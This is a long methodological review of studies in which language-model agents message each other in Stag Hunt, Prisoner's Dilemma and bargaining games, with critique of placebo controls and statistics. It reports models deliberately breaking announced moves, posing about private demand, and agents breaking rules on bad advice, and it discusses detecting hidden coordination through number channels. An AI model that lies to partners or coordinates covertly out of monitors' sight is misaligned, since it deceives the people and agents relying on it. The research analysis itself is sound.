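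The split is less stable for the two models that El Mir and colleagues added to the original four. GPT-4o gave up permanently in all 27 trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in all 17 trials in groups of four and in 8 of 14 in groups of six. GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In one such game, all the players had said "stag", but GPT-4o took the differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty.

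### What the liar gains

With these payoffs, the constant liar gains nothing when other players believe it. A model in its place would have done far better by keeping its word, since players in groups without a liar averaged 8.0 points per round.

The honest players averaged 1.5 points when one player in the group always lied. If all four had hunted hare in silence, each would have scored 3. Compared with that outcome, Δ_R is −1.5 and Δ_S is 0. This counts as manipulation only if the liar wanted the others to hunt stag, and it had no scoring incentive to want this.

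It is also unclear how much of the harm the lie caused. El Mir and colleagues list no condition in which the defector stays silent, admits to hunting hare or broadcasts an unrelated word. The honest players can see past moves, so cooperation would probably fall after the first round whatever the defector had said. The drop from 98% to 43% therefore measures their response to a betrayal, and some of it would occur without a false message.

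The first round is the best test of the lie's effect, because the players have only each other's words to judge by. If the defector had said "hare" and the others had believed it, they would all have hunted hare and got 3 points each. Instead, 98% of them hunted stag and got nothing. A defector who said nothing might have done as much damage, since the honest players' three cooperative words could have been persuasive enough. Qwen was still citing those words later, when it listed "together", "coordinate" and "pledge" alongside "stag" as reasons for trying a fifth time.

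A defector that sends a random word would serve as a placebo. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, players in single-round games reacted to numbers that other players had chosen but not to injected noise, though words may not work the same way. An experimenter could also change the payoffs so that a hare hunter earns more when others hunt stag, as in Farrell and Rabin's version. The liar would then have something to gain, and its score would show whether lying helped.

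El Mir and colleagues believe that a less predictable liar does profit. Their part-time liar always says "stag" but randomly hunts hare half the time. The honest players kept trying for stag in 61% of their choices, and all four players hunted stag in 12% of rounds. The liar averaged 2.64 points per round and the honest players 2.37, which El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% premium for keeping the others uncertain.

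The margin of error on each average is more than 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Both the part-time liar and the honest players earned less than the 3 points they would have got by hunting hare every time without communicating. When the liar hunted stag, the other three all joined it only about a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.4 points.

### Models that choose whether to lie

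The liar in that experiment was a script, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose to lie. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick decide for themselves whether to lie. Five players play ten rounds of each of six games. In each round, they write a private plan, announce a move in turn and then choose what to do.

In groups of identical models, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending more on the game than on the model. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In Weakest Link, where the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3% and Claude broke none. Weakest Link resembles the Stag Hunt, since the players do well only if everyone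 joins in, so a player who lies in every round is probably an unusual opponent in such a game.

Judging by the models' private plans, most of the lying was deliberate. In the games with the most broken announcements, models had already written over 90% of the breaks into those plans. But a broken announcement didn't always hurt anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 points per player, while the GPT-5.2 groups, which ordered the expensive dish, got 2.00.

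In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues found clearer signs of exploitation when they mixed the models. Some models treated an announcement as a commitment and others treated it as cheap talk, and payoff gaps reached 5.00 points. These gaps show which model came out ahead, but not whether the losing model would have done better without announcements. Testing that would require running the same mixed groups with no announcements.

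### Telling players what they cannot see

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could see each word in groups without a liar. In the ring, players saw only their two neighbours' words. In the star, one central player saw every word, and the others saw only the central player's. Only some groups' prompts mentioned the restriction. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four players hunted stag.

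| Who sees the words | Players told | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

In the ring, the rate fell from 100% to 5% when players were told about the restriction, although the hidden words were the same in both versions. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that players who know about hidden messages worry about the intentions of the players whose messages they can't see, while players who don't know take the words they see at face value.

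The two versions also differ in other ways. For the groups that were not told, El Mir and colleagues removed the number of players from the prompt, because a player who knew there were four would notice that words were missing. They also hid the past moves of players whose words were hidden. Hiding the moves can't have mattered in the ring, where everyone hunted stag from the first round. The prompt for the groups that were told included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?"

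The stated number of players seems to matter by itself. In the earlier experiment, the groups without a liar saw every word, knew that there were four players and got no statement about visibility. They succeeded in 77% of rounds. The untold groups in the top row of the table had the same information except for the stated number of players, and they succeeded every time. It's hard to see why, because a player who sees all the words can count them.

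Comparing groups whose prompts have the same form gives a fairer estimate. Hiding some of the words in a ring lowered the success rate from 70% to 5% among the groups that were told about the restriction, but made no difference among those that were not. Disclosure therefore probably had a large effect, but the question about safety may account for part of it. El Mir and colleagues could separate the two by disclosing the restriction without asking the question.

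When a channel is restricted to limit the influence of messages, the effect depends on whether the players know about the restriction. Players still coordinated under the undisclosed ring, although they saw fewer words. Disclosing the ring nearly eliminated coordination, even in a group with nobody to fear.

El Mir and colleagues then added a constant liar to the disclosed star and concluded that the liar and the restriction make each other's damage worse. Their figures only weakly support this. Without a liar, players in the disclosed star hunted stag 24% of the time. The honest players' rate was 13% with a liar in the centre and 28% with a liar at the edge. The honest players also earned slightly more with the liar in the centre than with no liar (2.6 points per round against 2.3), because they gave up on the stag more often.

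No condition combined a liar with an undisclosed restriction. The players who had not been told about the restriction were the most willing to trust what they read, so they might also have been the easiest to deceive.

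## Number-only messages and placebo messages

Unlike the word "stag", a list of numbers usually has no meaning before the game begins. *When Numbers Start Talking*, which Alessio Buscemi and five colleagues released in January 2026 and greatly extended in October, examines how language models use a channel that permits only numbers. It also includes placebo messages, which help separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message.

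### Eight message conditions

Two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3) play each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, which has the same structure as Chicken, two stuck travellers would each like the other to clear the road. In Harmony, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Each player's prompt describes it as either cooperative or selfish and does not reveal the other player's personality.

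| Condition | What the players see before they move |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| English | A free-text message from each player |
| Message numbers | Ten numbers from each player, whose prompt asks for a message to the other |
| Filler numbers | Ten numbers from each player, whose prompt asks for a random sequence |
| Injected noise | Ten numbers from a random number generator in place of each player's message |

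The three kinds of numbers each come in a decimal and a hexadecimal (base-16) version, which makes eight conditions. In every round where the players write, player 1 writes a message first, and player 2 reads the result before writing its own. Both then see both messages and choose their moves. Buscemi and colleagues ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games for every combination of model, game, pair of personalities and condition, for a total of 26,880 games.

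### What the channel could carry and what the models sent

Each decimal number has at most three digits, so there are 1,000 possible numbers and 1,000¹⁰ possible messages. A message can carry about 100 bits, more than six times as much as one word from a vocabulary of 50,000. The hexadecimal version can carry 120 bits.

The models mostly sent a few numbers. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 82% of the numbers that GPT-4o sent were 0 or 1, and in Harmony 65% were 5. Across all models and games, the five most common numbers made up between 65% and 100% of the decimal output in single-round play. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku most often sent the payoff that each player gets if both cooperate, which is 5 in Harmony, 4 in the Stag Hunt, 3 in Snowdrift and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mistral and DeepSeek mostly sent 1. Since 1 is not a payoff in this version of the Stag Hunt, a general tendency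 to send small numbers probably explains part of the pattern.

In Le Treust and Tomala's model, entropy measured the investors' uncertainty about a project. It also measures how varied a sender's output is. With more than two symbols, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, where p is the probability of each symbol. A sender that writes 5 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time, and 0 a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits per number. A sender that picks evenly from all 1,000 numbers has an entropy of nearly 10 bits per number.

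Buscemi and colleagues divide the entropy by log₂ m, where m is how many different numbers appeared, so a score of 1 means each number appeared equally often. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o used 39 different numbers and scored 0.394. The entropy was therefore 0.394 × log₂ 39, or about 2.1 bits per number, which gives at most 21 bits per ten-number message. The true figure per message must be lower, because one number is often enough to predict the rest. For example, in 18 of the 50 single-round Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o, the cooperative player sent ten 3s and the selfish player sent ten 5s.

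GPT-4o's message numbers had much lower entropy than its filler numbers, which fell slightly short of true randomness. Buscemi and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a sign of structured signalling. But GPT-4o was told to produce "a random sequence" only for the filler, so the difference may only show that it followed this instruction. A fairer comparison would be to ask for ten numbers without mentioning randomness or a message.

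They also suggest that people who monitor AI agents for hidden coordination should look for the gap between the agents' numbers and true randomness. The gap appeared in all 128 combinations they checked, but half of those used filler numbers. A monitor that relied on it would therefore detect numbers written by a language model, whether or not the agents were using them to communicate.

Low entropy doesn't show that a message is informative. A player reveals nothing about its plans if it always sends ten 5s, which gives an entropy of zero, or if it sends random numbers, which give the highest possible entropy. In the Stag Hunt, the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o was ten 4s against ten 3s. It occurred in 18 games, and the cooperative player then hunted stag in nine and hare in nine.

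### Testing whether moves depend on messages

Buscemi and colleagues tested for positive listening by measuring the mutual information between the message a player received and the move it made. They used the same calculation as Lowe and colleagues' causal influence measure, but took the frequencies from finished games instead of feeding each message to the receiver. The result therefore reflects any association between message and move, whatever caused it. Suppose 50 players receive mostly 3s and 40 of them cooperate, while another 50 receive mostly 5s and 10 of them cooperate. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to predict every move.

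Small samples produce some association by chance, so Buscemi and colleagues randomly reassigned the messages among the games 300 times. They counted a result as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions had at least as much mutual information as the real data. They reduced each message to its most frequent number. They ran the test separately for each model, game, pair of personalities and number base, and left out combinations with too few observations or where everyone made the same move.

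| Kind of numbers | Significant results, single-round games | Significant results, ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Message numbers | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Filler numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Injected noise | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance would produce about three significant results in each cell. The injected noise produced no more than that, and the numbers written by models produced well over that in every case. Because the most frequent number is a poor summary of a random list, Buscemi and colleagues repeated the single-round test with the average of the ten numbers. The difference remained, as 28 of 117 results were significant for the models' numbers and 3 of 53 for noise.

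The paper concludes that receivers respond to features of the numbers that other models write, but that this does not establish a shared code. A receiver might react to a row of 5s even if the sender meant nothing by it.

Asking the models to communicate made no difference in single-round play, where filler numbers predicted moves slightly more often than message numbers did. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the January version of the study that numbers matter strategically only when agents write them in order to coordinate. That version covered only GPT-4o and had no receiver test. It also gave its Snowdrift game the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, an error that the October version corrects. Message numbers predicted moves more often than filler numbers in the ten-round games, but players in those games see the earlier moves and messages, which can influence both what they write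 and what they do next.

### How the association could arise without listening

Buscemi and colleagues argue that the single-round result must come from listening, because the received message is the only input that varies from game to game. But each player also sees its own message before it moves, and that message varies too.

Suppose player 1 tends to cooperate after writing 3s and to defect after writing 5s, and player 2 tends to copy what it reads. Player 2's message will then predict player 1's move even if player 1 never reads it. Replies do depend on the first message. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative player sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). The selfish player dropped the first two, appended the next two in the sequence, sent back the result and defected.

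The same objection doesn't apply to player 2. Player 1 writes before player 2 has done anything, so if player 1's message predicts player 2's move within one kind of pair, player 2 must have responded to it, perhaps through the reply it wrote. Testing player 2 alone would be much more convincing, but the published counts combine both players.

Combining the two players' data causes a more serious problem when one player is cooperative and the other selfish. Imagine 50 games in which the cooperative player always sends 3s and cooperates, the selfish player always sends 5s and defects, and neither reads the other's messages. The pooled data contain 50 players who received 5s and cooperated, and 50 who received 3s and defected. The mutual information between messages received and actions is 1 bit, the highest possible value, although no message influenced an action. The most common Snowdrift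 exchange between GPT-4o players was very close to this.

Filler numbers could produce the same illusion. The cooperative player seems always to have written first, so any regular difference between first and second lists would be enough, for instance if models avoid repeating what they have just read. Injected noise can't produce the illusion because neither personality nor order affects the random number generator, so the clean result for noise doesn't rule this explanation out.

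The shuffling method determines whether the problem affected the counts. If it kept player 1's messages separate from player 2's, the shuffled data would contain the same illusion and the test would discount it. Buscemi and colleagues say only that they reassigned messages across runs. Mixed pairs make up 32 of the 96 combinations for each kind of number, more than the 21 and 23 significant results, so they could in principle account for all of those results. They are also the pairs most likely to have qualified for the test. Mistral, for example, usually played exactly as its personality suggested, so two cooperative or two selfish copies tended to make the same move every time. Counting the results separately for each type of pair and each player would answer the question without new games.

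### Opposite effects in different models

The messages changed how often the players cooperated, but not in a consistent direction. Buscemi and colleagues tested 13 comparisons that they picked to support the claims in their text, and all were statistically significant. The table gives five, all from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Figures for ten-round games are from the final round.

| Model | Players | Rounds | Cooperation in one condition | Cooperation in another |
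|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mixed | 1 | 49% in silence | 34% with decimal message numbers |
| Mistral Large | Both cooperative | 1 | 59% with injected noise | 95% in the other six conditions |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Both selfish | 1 | 2% with English | 53% with decimal message numbers |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | 10 | 53% with English | 19% with numbers of any kind |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both selfish | 10 | 18% with English | 96% with numbers of any kind |

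In the ten-round games, GPT-4o cooperated more with English messages than with number-only messages, including when two selfish copies played each other. DeepSeek cooperated far less with English than with numbers. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that a channel's effect depends on how a model plays by default. DeepSeek tends to cooperate even when its prompt calls it selfish, and English was the only kind of message that reliably reduced this cooperation.

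An earlier paper by the same team, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), tested free-text messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma in three languages and found mixed effects. Messages generally improved Llama 4 Maverick's results in Arabic and English but worsened them in Vietnamese, and they made GPT-4o's results slightly worse in all three. We therefore can't predict from an experiment with one model in one language whether a channel will improve or worsen another model's results.

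Two cooperative Mistral players cooperated much less when they saw random numbers than when they saw nothing, though which random numbers they saw made no difference. This is consistent with the receiver test, where random numbers had no effect, because that test only measures whether players react differently to different lists of numbers. Claude Haiku, by contrast, cooperated more in ten-round games with any kind of message than with none, and often most with random numbers.

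Cooperation rates don't show who gained, because they average the two players. We can make a rough estimate for the first row of the table by assuming that the selfish GPT-4o never cooperates, which is how two selfish copies play in silence. The cooperative player must then cooperate in 98% of silent games and 68% of games with number-only messages. If both players defect, each gets a penalty of 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets a penalty of 5. Under this assumption, allowing number-only messages lowers the cooperative player's average penalty from 4.96 to 4.36 and raises the selfish player's from 0.06 to 0.96.

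If that is right, the channel helped the player who was being exploited, which is the opposite of manipulation. The selfish player may have given itself away. Its usual message in this game was ten 0s, the penalty it would get by defecting against a cooperator. Selfish players could be just as frank in English, and one told its partner that they should both choose the uncooperative option.

### One-sentence messages and steadier play

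Having the players write at the same time and changing messages after the fact can avoid two of the researchers' doubts about numbers. Nunzio Lorè and two colleagues did both in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), using short English sentences. They paired copies of four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each pair played ten rounds of one of the same four games, described in the prompt as a neutral interaction or as a matter of business, environmental policy, friendship, teamwork or diplomacy. Half of the 19,200 pairs were silent.

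In the other half, each player sent one short sentence per round without seeing what its partner was writing. The prompt included instructions to use no more than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and not to reveal the chosen action, but players could still talk about shared benefit or trust.

Lorè and colleagues found that players changed their action from the previous round 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. A player that cooperates at random with a fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed one half, so the higher rate without messages means that the players were alternating. In silence, 92% of Qwen players and 83% of Granite players changed their action in every round, even in Harmony, where cooperating is always better.

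Qwen and Granite account for most of the average effect. With messages, Qwen's switching rate fell from 94% to 11% and Granite's from 92% to 18%, while Gemma's fell from about 32% to 17% and Falcon's from 37% to 29%. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would explain the frequent switching without messages. They always labelled the options A and B and listed them in the same order, so they can't distinguish this tendency from strategic indecision. The messages may have interrupted a verbal habit more than they resolved uncertainty about the partner.

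Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became significantly steadier with messages and 5, all involving games between friends or teammates, became less steady.

Messages also raised the average payoff in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round, and the share of rounds in which one player defected against a cooperator fell from 33% to 20%. By the definitions used here, this is coordination on average, with less exploitation than without messages. These changes are not purely an effect of the channel, because the prompt for players who could send messages also included several paragraphs about how to write them and how far to trust them.

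### Replaying a decision with a different message

To find out what in the message mattered, Lorè and colleagues reran 38,400 of the model's decisions from the games with messages. They kept the instructions and the record of earlier rounds, and changed only the latest message or the label identifying its sender. They then measured the probability the model gave to each action.

From these probabilities they calculated the expected rate of switching. If a player chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next, it switches with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This equals

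(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The first term is large when the player's inclination changes between rounds, and the other two are large when the player is undecided within a round. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the expected switching rate is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.34, of which 0.30 comes from indecision.

The irrelevant text was always "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides." The table shows how many percentage points each version reduced the expected switching rate by, compared with deleting the message. A negative figure means the rate increased.

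| Text shown before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, labelled as the partner's | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Player's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the player's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Player's own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text with no sender | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
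| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Qwen's switching rate depended heavily on whom the prompt named as the message's author. The partner's exact words lowered the rate by 12.9 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner, but by only 4.4 points when it presented them as the player's own. Who actually wrote the words made almost no difference, possibly because two copies of one model write similar sentences under the same instructions.

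Qwen's own message also made it steadier, by 4.7 points. This gives some support to the worry that a player's move in the number games may depend partly on what it wrote itself.

The measured effect of content depends on the control. Compared with irrelevant text under the partner's name, the real message makes all four models steadier, by 21.1 points for Qwen, 10.2 for Granite, 6.0 for Gemma and 4.9 for Falcon. Compared with irrelevant text that has no sender, it still makes Qwen steadier, but it has no effect on Falcon and makes Granite slightly less steady.

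The placebo causes part of this disagreement. It is odd for a negotiating partner to suddenly remark that squares have four sides, and all four models became less steady when their partner seemed to behave this way. Of Qwen's 21.1 points, 12.9 come from the benefit of the real message and 8.2 from the harm done by the placebo. For Granite, the whole difference comes from the placebo's harm. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) warns of a similar problem with language models that exchange internal data instead of text, where similar overall results can come from components that have opposite effects.

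The replays also leave most of Granite's improvement unexplained. Messages cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games, yet deleting the latest one made no clear difference. Lorè and colleagues suggest that earlier messages or the accumulated record of play reduced the switching. The longer prompt may also have contributed, because it remained in the replays without the message. Running whole games with placebo messages from the first round would help separate these causes.

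In another set of replays, Lorè and colleagues used one of two stock sentences as the partner's message, one about seeking mutual benefit and the other about maximising its own score. They also set the partner's last recorded action to either A, the cooperative option, or B. Compared with the friendly sentence, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching rate by 11.9 points when the partner had just played A and lowered it by 24.3 points when the partner had just played B. The other three models showed the same pattern with different magnitudes. The models apparently switched more often when a partner's message didn't match its last move, so the same sentence can have opposite effects at different points in a game.

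Lorè and colleagues then compared the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon after the friendly sentence with their activity after the selfish one, at several layers. Removing that difference from one late layer of Qwen during Prisoner's Dilemma games raised its switching rate from 6% to 70%. This suggests that Qwen's steadiness depends on something related to the content of messages. However, they didn't test whether removing an arbitrary component of the same layer would also disrupt play.

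### Choosing a placebo

A placebo should resemble a real message in everything except the content under test. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, came closer to this in an experiment that used office tasks rather than games. One agent recommends what to do about a request, such as a payment, and a second agent chooses whether to check the requirements first, act at once or do nothing. Zhu generated each recommendation once, then showed the second agent that recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message.

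When a requirement was missing, the second agent broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. About 4 percentage points of the increase therefore came from receiving any message and about 16 from the content of the real message. The placebo also raised task completion when nothing was wrong with the request, from 56% with no message to 66%.

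The content effect came almost entirely from bad advice. In a follow-up with 959 of the recommendations, the agents broke the rules in 218 of the 219 cases where the message recommended acting at once, and in none of the 713 where it recommended checking first. Changing the sender's name had almost no effect on the average. It changed 6% of the choices, but rerunning identical prompts in a smaller sample changed 7%. Such reruns are a useful check on any replay experiment, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently. The small effect of the sender's name doesn't contradict Qwen's sensitivity to labels, because Zhu replaced one sender with another and never told an agent that it had written the message itself.

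Injected noise is a poor match for number-only messages because the models mostly send small numbers, often the same one ten times, which a random list rarely resembles. An experimenter could instead deliver a real message from a different game, which would contain the usual 3s and 5s but have no connection with the current sender's plans. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this control with agents that exchange internal data, and adds another in which an agent receives its own message back. In Buscemi and colleagues' games, the experimenter could hold a player's own ten numbers fixed and swap only the ten it receives. If the player's move changed more often than it does when the same prompt is rerun, the received numbers must have influenced it.

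## Bargaining with and without words

An experimenter can remove all communication between players from a Stag Hunt, but not from a price negotiation, because the players have to exchange offers and each offer carries information about the player who makes it. The experimenter can only compare offers alone with offers accompanied by words. Liang and Xu (2026) made this comparison in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

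### What an offer reveals

In Liang and Xu's game, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit and a retailer resells it for $60. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The supplier considers the two equally likely. The players take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Each round of delay multiplies a player's profit by a patience factor between 0.4 and 0.9, which both players know.

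An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it is more than 50% likely to sell. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. After allowing for random variation in sales, the two sides can share a surplus of about $2,161 in the first case and $961 in the second.

Buyers who made the first offer revealed their private information about demand. They asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units, about halfway between the two.

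A buyer can say that demand is weak at no cost, but to back this up with an offer it has to order 40 units and give up the other sales. Suppose the buyer keeps a share s of the surplus whichever kind of buyer it appears to be. With high demand and an honest order, it earns 2,161s. If it poses as a low-demand buyer, it earns that buyer's profit of 961s plus about $239, because it is almost certain to sell all 40 units. Posing therefore pays only if

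961s + 239 > 2,161s,

which requires s to be below about 0.20.

Liang and Xu had another language model read the buyers' messages and private reasoning. It judged that high-demand buyers were posing as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns. Theory predicts more posing when the buyer is impatient and the seller is patient, because the seller can then demand most of the surplus. But the models posed less in that setting (9.2% of turns) than when both sides were patient (17.8%). Liang and Xu treat this as a departure from theory. However, impatient buyers kept about 40% of the surplus in these games, not the 13% that theory predicts, so by the calculation above they had little reason to pose.

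Players who can exchange only offers still have a fairly large channel. If quantities run up to 100 and payments up to $5,000 in whole dollars, a player can choose among 500,000 offers. Each offer can carry about 19 bits, more than a one-word channel carries.

### How the models bargained

The study includes 9,840 negotiations. In 2,160 of them, each model bargained with a copy of itself and could attach a short message to every offer or reply. Another 2,160 repeated these games without messages. In another 1,440, the companies' most capable models played each other. The rest varied other settings, such as the patience factors and how much a model reasoned before answering.

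Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every player makes the best available move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly. With words, the models agreed in 98.9% of games and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. After losses from delay, they kept 66.2% of the possible surplus, while equilibrium players would have kept 96.4%.

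The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does. When the seller was much less patient than the buyer, the buyer got 71% instead of the equilibrium share of 91%.

A model's share of the surplus as a buyer against its own copy depends as much on how well it sells as on how well it buys. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, got 91% of the surplus when buying from itself, but about 60% when buying from the other two companies' models. When selling to those models, it kept 27%, so it apparently did well as a buyer against itself because its copy was a weak seller.

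### Taking the words away

Removing the messages made little difference on average.

| All nine models | Offers and words | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of possible surplus achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Buyer's share of the surplus | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 46.5% | 45.2% |

The most capable models agreed every time in both versions. Among the three weakest, agreement fell from 96.8% to 90.6%.

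The next table shows the results by model.

| Model | Buyer's share, with words | Buyer's share, offers only | Surplus achieved, with words | Surplus achieved, offers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
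| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B account for nearly 90% of the average loss of surplus. Most of the other models could find a good contract using offers alone.

Without words, the buyer's share rose significantly for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and fell significantly for Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro. The evidence for Gemini-3-Pro is weak (p = 0.033). If words had no effect on any model, nine comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about a quarter of the time.

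The large shift for GPT-4o-mini may come from bad arithmetic. With words, 36% of its deals lost money for one side, usually the buyer. In one deal, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and lost $239 while the seller made $1,200, so the buyer's share of the surplus was −25%. The averages apparently include such deals, so the buyer's average share could jump if buyers overpaid less often or if more sellers sold below cost.

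Liang and Xu write that the ordering of the three companies persists without words. This holds for the companies' most capable models, where OpenAI's buyer gets the smallest share and Alibaba's the largest, but not for the averages over each company's three models. With words, the averages are 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. Without words, they are 52%, 46% and 67%, so OpenAI's average moves above Google's, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini.

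### Persuasion, manipulation or the prompt

GPT-5-mini's results look like manipulation at first, because words helped the seller at the buyer's expense. Multiplying each side's share by the surplus achieved gives buyers about 39% of the possible surplus with words and 48% without, and sellers 55% with words and 45% without. For Gemini-3-Flash, words helped the buyer at the seller's expense.

However, the sellers' messages count as manipulation only if they changed what the buyers did. The buyers may instead have revealed too much. According to a language model that classified the messages, buyers told the truth about their demand in about half of their turns, and high-demand buyers made false claims about it in only 4.0% of theirs. A seller who learns that demand is high can hold out for a larger payment, so an honest buyer can do worse without being manipulated.

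Writing a message may also change the writer's own offer. A model that has to justify a price might choose one that is easier to defend, even if the other side never reads the justification.

The prompts could matter too. In the version with words, the seller's prompt, but not the buyer's, includes advice to use messages to "negotiate, probe, or justify". Liang and Xu don't print the prompts for the version without words. If they removed the advice together with the messages, they changed the seller's instructions more than the buyer's. To explain the results, the advice would have to help OpenAI's sellers and hurt Google's. That is possible, since models often respond differently to the same instruction.

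Insincere talk was common, but it didn't predict whether words helped buyers or sellers. The classifier found a public appeal to fairness combined with purely self-interested private reasoning in 56.5% of turns. Liang and Xu call these labels exploratory, and a self-interested player can still make a fair offer. OpenAI's buyers and sellers showed this combination equally often, yet words helped the sellers of its two smaller models. Google's sellers showed it more often than its buyers, in 72.5% of turns against 63.2%, yet words helped the buyers for two of its three models.

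The cleaner comparison suggested for the one-word Stag Hunt would test several of these explanations. Both versions would use the same prompts, but one would not deliver the messages. If GPT-5-mini's buyers did equally badly in both, the cause would be the prompt or the act of writing. A third version could attach a message from another negotiation with a similar offer, as a placebo. Delivering only the seller's messages would show whether the buyers lost because of what they read or what they disclosed. Every wordless game paired a model with a copy of itself, so games between different models would also be needed to show whether GPT-5-mini is persuasive as a seller or easily persuaded as a buyer.

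### Warm and dominant negotiators

Another way to study words is to vary the style of the negotiators. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each played every other in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. (Liang and Xu cite a version published in 2026 with 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.)

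The chair negotiation was only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, and both sides could gain by giving way on the issues that mattered less to them. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. They also measured dominance.

Warm agents reached agreement more often in both kinds of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value in total. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more value.

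A lower average score per deal doesn't show that warm agents give too much away once they are close to a deal, because they may also be closing more difficult negotiations. Suppose a cold agent closes 60 of 100 negotiations and earns 50 points in each, for a total of 3,000. A warm agent closes the same 60 on the same terms, plus 20 difficult ones that earn it 20 points each. Its total is higher, at 3,400, but the 20 extra deals lower its average to 42.5 points per deal.

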